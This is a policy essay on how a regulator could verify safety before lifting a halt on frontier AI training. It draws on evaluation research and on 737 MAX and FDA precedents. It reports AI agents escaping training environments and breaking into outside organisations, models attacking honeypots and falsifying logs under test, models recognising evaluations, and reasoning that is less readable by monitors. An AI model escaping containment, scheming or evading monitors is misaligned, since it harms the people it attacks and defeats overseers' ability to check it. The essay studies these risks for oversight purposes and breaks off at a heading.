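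Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that regulation can produce "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official requirements and stop there instead of competing on safety. This is a fair worry about a fixed list of tests that companies know in advance, but it applies less when testers change their tests and don't announce them. Companies could also still do more than the government asked.

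Political direction is a more serious problem. A secretary who serves at the president's pleasure could halt a company that had annoyed the White House or lift a halt on one that had pleased it. The Kill Switch bill guards against wrongful halts by letting the company go to court and requiring the Secretary to report the order to Congress. It has no equivalent protection against lifting a halt too early. The company would be unlikely to appeal, nobody else could appeal under the bill, and the Secretary would not have to report the decision to Congress.

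European enforcement is also under political pressure. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could raise tensions further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement, which suggests they feared the leaders would not. The best response to such pressure is to separate the testing from the decision. If testers had fixed terms and published their findings, with secrets removed, before the minister decided, the minister could still overrule them but would have to do it openly.

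A government's power also stops at its border, and the leading laboratories' models, engineers and computers are mostly in the United States. The Commission can fine an American company or keep its model off the European market, but it can't send officers into a data centre in Texas. In June Anthropic cut access to two of its models to comply with a US national security order, and Virkkunen responded that Europe was "not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). If the US government can restrict who uses a model, it may be able to restrict who inspects it. A European halt on sales wouldn't stop training in America either. The threat of fines gives the Commission real influence over what evidence it sees, but only the US government could reliably stop an American training run and inspect it on site.

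Most of these powers cover models on the market, but a halted model is usually internal. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as exempting only research and testing done before any deployment, internal or external, but considers it uncertain how the Act treats general-purpose models that a company uses only internally. However, KultureGeek notes that companies with the riskiest models must assess and reduce the risks of developing them.

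Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were contesting whether the Act covers the break-ins. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules while a model is in testing, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

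Even if the courts accept the official's reading, the Commission's authority over a model in testing would begin only after an escape had done damage. It is also unclear whether that authority would last once the company had contained the model again, which is when someone has to decide whether training can resume. Legislators could settle this by requiring any developer that halts frontier work because of a serious incident, voluntarily or under orders, to let the regulator test the model and the repairs before restarting. But a developer might keep working to avoid the inspection, so the duty would have to begin with the incident rather than with the company's decision to stop.

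## The view that outside access cannot make the evidence good enough

Some critics think that a regulator with every power that supporters of inspection want still couldn't tell whether to lift a halt. Its testers could run the halted model, read every log and question any engineer under oath, so they would know everything the developer knows. But the developer doesn't know whether its model is safe either, and nobody yet has a reliable way to find out.

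The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, has made this argument most fully. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities, because completing a task shows that the model can do it. They argue that no test can set an upper limit, because testers can't tell when they have drawn out everything the model can do. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

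A regulator worried about criminals only needs to be better than the criminals at drawing out a model's abilities. A misaligned model is a harder problem, because it may use its own abilities better than any tester can. Barnett and Thiergart add that a honeypot can catch a model misbehaving but can't provide robust evidence that it is aligned. They recommend independent audits with the same access that developers have, but say audits don't fix these limits. They write that "we do not have an adequate answer" to the question of what would ensure safety.

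The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is still difficult to prove with high confidence that a system can't do particular dangerous things. The theory behind a safety argument can also be wrong. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth.

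Part of the problem is that the same number of clean tests gives weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose that a dangerous model causes harm in one test out of 100 and an acceptable one in one out of 200, and that the regulator again starts with a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. If 520 tests turn up no harm, that chance falls to about 2%. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 16%.

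The number of clean tests needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p\,(1-r)}$$

where $p$ is the dangerous model's rate of harm, $r$ is the acceptable model's rate as a fraction of $p$, and $\tau$ is the factor by which the regulator wants to shrink the odds of danger. Cutting the odds tenfold takes about 460 clean tests when the dangerous model causes harm once in 100 tests, but about 460,000 when it does so once in 100,000. A catastrophe that nobody has yet seen may well be rarer than that.

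### Models that recognise tests

Kaur's formula assumes that the tests are roughly independent, which they aren't if the model recognises them. In the earlier example, where half of unsafe systems recognised the test, one pass left a 12% chance that the system was unsafe. If the same half recognise every test, further passes cannot bring that chance below about 11%. If no system recognised the tests, two passes would bring it to 0.3%.

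Models have become better at recognising tests without anyone training them to do it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve the abilities of the company's o3 model, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on alignment tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

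These alignment tests came from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that a new training method significantly reduced scheming, but that models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results. In one test, which pressures the model to falsify a log, the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of the stretch that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied and the release of o3. Over the same period, the share of cases in which the model reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest, or just not to mention the grading. The researchers could not yet tell which, although they had the checkpoints, the training records and the chains of thought, and an inspector with the same material would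 be no better placed to tell.

Later models have recognised tests more often. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) apparently refers to this case when it describes an outside evaluator that declined because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo found Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort the figure was 50.6%. Apollo had three days for its tests and saw little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

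These figures count only what the models wrote down, so they are a lower limit, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models with public weights all distinguished internally between tests and real use.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the conflicting results. The OpenAI and Apollo study found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, but a 2026 study of models with public weights found at most small effects on their answers. If the effect is usually small, Astra's 41.1% is less alarming than it looks, but a regulator needs to know the size of the effect in the halted model. *EvalDetectBench*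 (2026) uses 746 transcripts to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. It can't show how large the effect is, because a model may spot a test and not act on it.

Full access to a model's internals might help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But because the researchers had trained in the behaviour themselves, they knew what to look for and could check that the adjustment had worked. A regulator examining a halted model would not have that knowledge to check its results against.

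A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. When the UK's AI Security Institute watched Astra carry out simulated attacks on software suppliers, Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly spotted a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. However, Anthropic's models broke into real systems after describing the real internet as a simulation. The institute was still running experiments to settle whether Astra's behaviour would carry over to the real world when OpenAI published its findings.

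### Reasoning that is harder to read

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) said that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is worse at detecting its misbehaviour. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. The system card adds that, without written reasoning, Astra can do harder tasks than earlier models could.

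OpenAI gave some reasons not to overreact. Its findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and in its alignment tests Astra broke security and safety rules less often than Sol. But it warned that if future models continued the trend, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitoring could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

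OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's reasoning became less informative. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and quite confident that the model's architecture did not cause Astra's greater control. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a design called looped transformers, mainly because other companies might copy and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, called for an industry-wide standard to prevent this. An inspector could confirm which architecture OpenAI used, but could not confirm a cause that OpenAI itself has not yet found.

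This affects how much anyone can conclude from the honeypot that Astra never attacked. According to OpenAI's system card, when Astra reasoned about grading in that test, it mostly wondered whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the trap had been built. At face value, this suggests that Astra did not spot the trap and simply stayed within its limits, but that conclusion relies on Astra's chain of thought, which OpenAI says has become less revealing.

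The same problem affects one of OpenAI's more realistic tests. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step. Monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. The gap was about as wide on tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, which is some evidence that it doesn't come from Astra recognising tests. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so some of the improvement could come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning.

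### Keeping the halt until the science improves

One conclusion is that the halt should stay. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to commit to conservative red lines and, if a test crosses one, to stop until they can make a more principled case for safety. They worry that economic and political pressure will otherwise produce quick, incomplete fixes. In another paper, MIRI researchers argued that regulation should also halt development when developers can't adequately justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that many of these assumptions currently can't be well justified. By that standard, probably none of the work halted in 2026 could have resumed.

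Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, extend this to the whole world through a treaty led by the United States and China. Their possible conditions for lifting the halt include a field of alignment research with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks), and a globally monitored project to build it. They think this could take decades. No developer could meet these conditions with evidence about its own model, however honest or complete.

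The halt would have to be worldwide to achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. MIRI's *Summary* of a related paper says the only course without an unacceptably high risk is for humanity to build an "off switch" for frontier development and probably use it for a long time.

This argument partly depends on the science improving during the halt, and some of it would, because researchers could keep studying existing models. But researchers found the rise in o3's test awareness by comparing checkpoints from a frontier training run, and the next such problem may show up only in a model that the halt prevents anyone from building. The case for waiting also depends on the stakes. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, which seems right, but the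 risk from four more weeks of one training run is presumably much smaller, though nobody can say by how much.

### Conditions that an outsider can check

The other conclusion is that the regulator should stop trying to establish whether the model is safe and limit what an unsafe model could do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that an ideal agreement might allow development based on an internationally approved safety case. They focus instead on limiting computing power because AI safety is still poorly understood.

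The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. To check a limit like this, inspectors first count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They then compare the developer's records with what the chips could have computed.

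Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre has 10,000 chips and that for four weeks the regulator allows the company to run existing models but not to train new ones. The chips can do 6.72 million chip-hours of work in that time. If inspectors can verify the records for 6.5 million of them, the 220,000 left unexplained are too few for a secret training run that needs a million. The inspectors would verify the records partly by rerunning a sample of the jobs in a facility that both sides trust with the company's secrets. Scher and Thiergart think such a facility would be hard to create between rival states, but a company and its own government might manage it more easily.

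A company under a limit on computing power could still be hiding other chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres with inspections and satellite images, including infrared ones, but training spread over many small sites would be harder to find. The limit also doesn't measure danger directly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for three years would allow models that would have needed 27 times as much computing power when it was set. A limit on training also doesn't restrict models that already exist, such as those behind the July attack.

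Physical isolation deals with that problem better. Reading configurations is a poor way to find mistakes like the one behind the September escape, and it is easier to check that a building has only one cable to the outside. An inspector could trace the cabling, seal the other ports and measure the traffic on the permitted line without reading any of the company's code. The regulator could also limit the speed of that line. At one megabit per second, copying out one terabyte of model weights would take about three months.

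Isolation doesn't prove that nobody carried a drive out of the building, so the regulator would also need searches and cameras. It also doesn't make the model's work safe to use elsewhere. If engineers take code the model wrote and run it on an ordinary network, the model has affected the outside world without escaping. A misaligned model might also persuade someone to help it. The regulator would have to decide what could leave the building and who would check it.

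Staged resumption restarts work in steps, with a check before each one. In August OpenAI did a version of this with its paused Astra workloads, prioritizing safety and alignment work, but it judged each step itself. A regulator could instead allow a week's worth of computing power at a time. Before allowing more, its inspectors would test the latest checkpoint, confirm that it came from the halted run, review the week's incidents and run drills of the automatic stop. To confirm a checkpoint's origin, Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests on secure hardware that can show whether the model's code and weights match those used in training, though they doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined government.

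The stages limit how much can go wrong between checks, but they don't prove that the next stage will be safe. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a dangerous ability might appear between two tests, or without the warning signs that evaluators expect. Shorter stages would help with the first problem but not the second. A model that recognises the checks could also behave well during every one.

Most of the technical methods that Scher and Thiergart describe would need years of research, but they think physical access can often replace them. For a halt in the near future, the conditions would mostly depend on inspectors counting chips and checking cables. These checks are crude, but they don't require anyone to understand the model.

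### What a regulator can already find out

MIRI's argument is strongest against a claim that a model is safe in general, but a decision to resume can involve narrower questions, such as whether the DNS route that the model used in September still works. In Kaur's terms, a test is valuable when it gives different results for faulty and sound systems. If a test detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound systems, one clean result cuts the odds of a fault ninefold. If a dangerous model causes a harm once in 1,000 tests and an acceptable model causes it half as often, it takes about 4,400 clean tests to cut the odds that the model is dangerous by the same factor.

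Testers can also measure misbehaviour that happens often. Sol attacked the honeypot in more than half of OpenAI's tests, so a few dozen tests would show whether a new model attacked as often. OpenAI cautions that Astra's clean record covers only two planted services and doesn't establish that the model would respect every limit. The AI Security Institute found that more explicit instructions to stay off the internet reduced Astra's out-of-scope attacks from 60 in 499 simulated runs to 2 in 500. A regulator could reasonably require such instructions but shouldn't rely on them alone.

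Supporters of a long halt can reply that the repaired fault wasn't the main problem, because closing the DNS route doesn't explain why the model looked for one. This is a good reply when a model's behaviour led to the halt, as it did in July and September, but a weaker one when the cause was just someone connecting the wrong cable.

Access is also useful when it doesn't settle the question. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought and see how often it mentioned being tested, so it could say that Astra's good results were weak evidence. Without that access, Apollo might have reported a low rate of misbehaviour, which readers could have taken at face value. A regulator that is as uncertain as the developer can at least respond by setting stricter conditions or refusing permission.

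The most serious objection to an indefinite halt is that a standard nobody can meet makes every halt permanent. Companies would then have a strong reason to hide any incident that might lead to an order and never to halt voluntarily, and every halt described earlier was voluntary. The standard would also be unfair if it applied only to halted work. If nobody can show that a frontier model is safe, neither can a competitor that uses the same methods and hasn't yet had, or noticed, an accident. Scher and colleagues avoid this inconsistency because they want to stop everyone. But a regulator deciding about one company's training run can't stop everyone, and keeping that run halted for decades would mostly move the work elsewhere.

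The regulator could instead decline to certify the model but still allow some training, one stage at a time, in an isolated building and with a limit on computing power. These conditions are much less useful for deciding whether to release the model, because a regulator can't isolate a product with millions of users. To approve a release, it would have to rely on evidence about how the model behaves.

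## How aviation and drug regulators lift bans on evidence from the applicant

Aviation and drug regulators routinely approve products based on evidence of how those products behave, and most of that evidence comes from the company seeking approval. The Boeing 737 MAX is an especially useful case because the same regulator judged it twice, badly in 2017 and much better in 2020.

### How Boeing's staff came to certify MCAS

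The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. Most aviation authorities do something similar. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), accepted that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved.

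The FAA had few staff to check Boeing's work on the 737 MAX. The Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. That left two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of them were new to the work. The FAA first delegated the approval of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, then delegated more as the project went on. The later work included safety documents on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, which the FAA had at first kept for itself.

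Boeing had added the MCAS software because the MAX's larger engines made the controls feel lighter than the rules allowed in some extreme manoeuvres. It designed the software for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests without updating the safety analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which signals MCAS relied on or how far it could move the tail. MCAS used one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly if that sensor was wrong.

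Some people at Boeing knew more about the 737 MAX's MCAS software than the FAA did. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. No rule required Boeing to disclose it. In 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

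Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international panel had found much the same gap in the FAA's knowledge.

The panel also found that Boeing's procedures discouraged its delegates from speaking to the FAA. A delegate with a concern had to try to settle it inside the company first, and had to file a summary of any technical conversation with the FAA. In a 2016 survey that a whistleblower gave the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39% of the Boeing delegates who replied said they perceived undue pressure. Apollo's terms at OpenAI may discourage people in a similar way to Boeing's procedures, because they require Apollo to involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee contacts it.

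The FAA's approval of MCAS was little more than ratification. Its documents would have looked much the same whether or not the software was safe. The software was unsafe, and faulty sensor readings triggered it on two nearly new aircraft, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

### What the FAA did before it lifted the ban

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. It lifted the ban 20 months later, on 18 November 2020. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, called the grounding the longest of any jetliner in US history.

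Boeing still supplied nearly all the evidence. According to the FAA's summary of the review (2020), Boeing developed the data and ran the tests unless the summary noted otherwise. FAA staff analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator tests and did about 50 hours of their own. This time, however, the agency delegated none of the judgements about the changes to MCAS. More than 40 of its staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review, about 30 years of full-time work for one person.

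The FAA's own tests took little more than 1% as many hours as Boeing's, but they changed the fix Boeing had to make. In June 2019, FAA pilots testing failures in a simulator found one unrelated to the sensors. A fault in a chip in a flight control computer could move the tail in much the same way as MCAS, and the pilots could not reliably recover quickly enough. The FAA's summary attributes the discovery to a joint review of the safety analysis with Boeing and describes the failure as extremely remote. Even so, the agency did not accept a fix that depended on pilots reacting quickly. Boeing had to redesign the software so that the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other, and testing of the new design continued until August 2020.

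The FAA also looked beyond the cause of the crashes and re-examined the whole system that controls the horizontal part of the tail. Some wires turned out to be closer together than a 2007 rule allowed, and a short circuit there could have moved the tail by itself. Nobody blamed the wiring for either crash, but Boeing had to reroute it in 12 areas of the aircraft. If the FAA had checked only the repair to MCAS, the MAX would have returned to service with two known kinds of fault.

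The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists several other checks. Crews from four airlines flew simulated emergencies, so the evidence on pilots' reactions no longer came only from Boeing's test pilots. The FAA audited Boeing's software process twice and flew its own certification tests in the week of 29 June 2020. A board of experts from NASA, the US Air Force, a federal transport research centre and the FAA, none of whom had worked on the original certification, reviewed the proposed changes. The FAA carried out the board's recommendations for the return to service before lifting the ban. It also published the design changes for comment, so pilots, engineers and victims' families could object before the decision.

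Foreign regulators no longer accepted the FAA's judgment without checking it. The FAA describes separate reviews by four foreign authorities, all using the same data from Boeing. The reviews were therefore less independent than they sound, because any result missing from the data would have been missing for everyone. But Europe's regulator also flew its own tests. It lifted its ban in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and set different conditions, including limits on certain precision landings. China did not approve the changes until December 2021. Airlines with international routes would have had little use for an American approval that other countries doubted, so the FAA and Boeing had good reason to satisfy foreign regulators.

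The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve individual delegates at companies like Boeing and assign each one an adviser within the agency. Before delegating the approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also bans interference with delegates, but a review panel that Congress created reported in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against them, for instance through pay.

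Penalties came late and fell mostly on the company. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a federal charge that its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Only about $244 million was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest compensated airlines. Prosecutors charged one pilot, whom a jury later acquitted.

The aviation magazine Flying reported that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still criticised the review and the FAA's alleged closeness to Boeing when the ban ended. The repair seems to have worked, as no MAX crashed in the same way during the next five years. In January 2024, however, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts that held it. The FAA had kept the job of certifying each new MAX, but its inspectors missed the fault. The agency had spent 20 months reviewing the design,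 which was sound in this respect, but its inspectors could not watch every bolt being fitted.

### How a drug trial restarts after a hold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stops clinical trials much more often than the FAA grounds airliners, and usually for much less time. A company must send the FDA its plans before it gives an experimental drug to people, and it may start the trial after 30 days if the agency doesn't object. The FDA can impose a clinical hold during those 30 days or later. The hold may cover the whole trial or only part of it, such as the highest dose.

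The FDA may impose a hold if patients face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information for the agency to judge the risk. It can therefore impose a hold even when it doesn't know how large the risk is. People who want AI developers to bear the burden of proof want AI regulators to have the same power.

The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, but it must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. To restart, the company has to answer every issue the agency raised. Once the FDA receives a complete answer, it has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it will stay. This deadline puts pressure on the agency, but if the agency misses it, the company still can't restart until the agency says it may.

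The FDA can realistically respond to a request to lift a hold within 30 days largely because it has a file on the drug before anything goes wrong. The company has already submitted its laboratory and animal studies, manufacturing methods and trial plan. It must report serious and unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. No authority had a comparable file on OpenAI's training environments when agents broke out of them in July 2026.

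A quick review can still go wrong. In July 2016 the FDA put a hold on a trial of JCAR015, a leukaemia treatment made from patients' own immune cells, after patients died of swelling in the brain. The developer, Juno Therapeutics, blamed a chemotherapy drug that it had recently added to prepare patients for the treatment. It proposed dropping the drug, and the FDA lifted the hold within a week. In November two more patients, who had not received that drug, died of the same swelling. Juno abandoned the treatment the next year and concluded that several factors had probably contributed to the swelling.

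The FDA let Juno restart its trial before anyone had tested the company's explanation. The explanation was plausible, and Juno seems to have believed it, but the evidence would have looked the same if the cells themselves had been dangerous. A regulator deciding on an AI restart would face the same problem if a company said it had found the reward that taught a model to escape, and would need to ask what the company had done to rule out other causes.

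### How the FDA checks a company's data

The FDA's strongest checks come later, when a company applies to sell a drug. It knows which trials to expect because companies running trials under its supervision send in each trial's plan, including the main outcome they will measure, before the results exist. It also receives the records of individual patients, so its statisticians can rerun the company's analysis or try a different one. Europe's drug regulator has mostly relied on companies' own analyses and did not begin a pilot with patient-level data until 2022.

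*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in medical journals. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive. Of the other 36, they published only three as negative and 11 in a form that made them look positive, and the remaining 22 never appeared. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51% in the FDA's reviews.

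This is the best-of-five problem with real data, and the FDA avoided it by knowing about all the trials in advance. A public register is a weaker safeguard. A 2007 law requires companies to register many trials and post the results, but it leaves out most first trials in humans. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) reported in *The Lancet* that only 41% of the trials due to post results under the law had done so on time. The FDA can get the full results because a company can't sell the drug without handing them over.

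Inspectors check whether the patients and their records are real by visiting hospitals and clinics that took part in a trial and comparing the records there with what the company submitted. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005, when it had around 200 inspectors for some 350,000 sites. Because inspectors choose the sites, and a hospital that fabricates records risks its reputation and possibly prosecution, even this low rate probably deters some fraud.

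Companies pay for much of this work. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA charged about $4.3 million for an application that included clinical data, whether or not it approved the drug. The FDA reports that industry fees paid for 65% of its work on human drugs in 2021. These fees do not protect the agency from political cuts. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, although it said this would not affect reviewers or inspectors.

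The deadlines that came with industry fees may be a bigger problem than the one critics worry about, that an agency dependent on fees will try to please the companies that pay them. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding is right, a regulator deciding whether to allow an AI restart should be able to extend its own deadline when the evidence is still unclear.

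### Where checking differed from ratification

The table compares the FAA's two decisions with the FDA's system.

| Feature | 737 MAX approval, 2017 | 737 MAX return, 2020 | Drug trials and approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the evidence | Boeing's delegates, for much of the design | FAA staff, for all changes to MCAS | FDA staff |
| What the regulator knew of the evidence | Key facts about MCAS scattered or missing; slow test result undisclosed | One combined safety analysis, with all test plans and reports | Trial plans before results; patient records with an application to sell |
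| What the regulator did itself | Very little on MCAS | About 50 hours of tests, two software audits, a review of the whole tail control system | New analyses of the data; inspections of a small share of sites |
| Who else checked | Foreign authorities that largely relied on the FAA | Outside experts, four foreign authorities, airline crews | Outside advisers on some drugs; regulators abroad |
| Effect of delay | Boeing missed its schedule | The ban continued | The hold continues |

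Boeing and the drug companies produced most of the evidence every time, so the amount that came from the applicant doesn't distinguish the good decisions from the bad ones. The quality of the decision depended much more on what the regulator could see and whether it chose some of the tests. JCAR015 is an exception, because the FDA had the file and made the judgement itself but still accepted an untested explanation of the cause.

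### What carries over to AI

Most of the institutional features could carry over without any progress in AI science. A regulator could make every judgement about a restart itself, open a file on each large training run before it starts, and charge a fee that doesn't depend on its decision. Developers could register their tests in advance and hand over full transcripts afterwards, so that the regulator could rescore the tests as the FDA's statisticians rerun a trial's analysis.

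A regulator could also require a company to look beyond the immediate cause of a halt, as the FAA did. OpenAI's red-teaming after the September escape covered more than the faulty DNS service, but only because OpenAI chose to do so. The FAA's experience suggests that even a few attacks chosen by a regulator might have been worthwhile.

Four advantages of aviation and drug regulators carry over much less well.

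The first is a stable product. The FAA approves one design, and Boeing needs approval for major changes to it. A drug's formula doesn't change between the trial and the pharmacy. But the purpose of a training run is to change the model. Boeing changed the MCAS software after doing the safety analysis, and the FAA lost track of it, which shows the risk of later changes. A developer can at least freeze a finished model before testing and releasing it, as long as any later update goes back to the regulator.

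Regulators in both industries also have agreed methods of assessment. The spacing of wires on the MAX broke a written rule, so the FAA didn't need to predict a crash to demand a change. Drug regulators accept randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, as the normal way to show that it works. No comparable method exists for showing how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Unlike an aircraft or a drug, a model can behave well because it has recognised a test. Containment is more like the wiring, because a regulator could write rules now for isolating a training environment, and an engineer could check whether a company had followed them.

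Aviation also has long records of failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cites a recent average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Engineers know roughly how often many parts fail and can estimate how often two will fail together. Developers have no comparable data on escapes by AI agents. Compulsory reporting of escapes and near misses would start a record, but models may change too quickly for it to predict much. The good record of earlier 737s was likewise little help in assessing MCAS, which was new to the family.

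The last advantage is a large supply of experts who don't work for the applicant. Regulators can hire from Airbus, airlines, air forces and NASA to find people who understand a Boeing safety analysis, and from universities and hospitals to find people who can criticise a drug trial. Far fewer people have trained a frontier model, and most of them work for a few laboratories.

Those laboratories employ comparable experts, so they could in principle check each other. OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models in 2025. But a rival might gain from prolonging a halt, or might go easy on a company that will review it next. Laboratories also would not willingly show rivals their model architecture. The regulator would do better to recruit people from several laboratories and bar them from cases involving their former employers. It would still have fewer people to choose from than the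 FAA or the FDA.

The best precedent depends on what the developer wants to resume. Releasing a frozen model is closer to approving an aircraft, except that there are no agreed tests for the model. Restarting a training run is more like an early drug trial, where nobody knows what the next dose will do. Doctors start with a few volunteers and a low dose, and wait for the results before giving more. The FDA relies on quick reports of harm and on its power to stop the trial again. An AI regulator could copy that approach, but trial volunteers agree to take the risk, unlike the organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into.

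## What each level of access has shown outside investigators

The FDA can call for patient records when it doubts a company's analysis. Outside investigators' access to AI companies has ranged from using a public chatbot to working in the company's office, and their findings have depended heavily on their level of access.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can get misleading results, and learn little about why a model fails, if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. It recommends also giving them white-box access to the model's weights and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access to the code, data, documentation and internal test results behind the model.

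Experience since then supports that conclusion, though the most useful kinds of access have been slightly different. The investigations of 2026 relied mainly on chains of thought, records of what agents did, and conversations with staff, and made little use of model weights.

### From answers to reasoning

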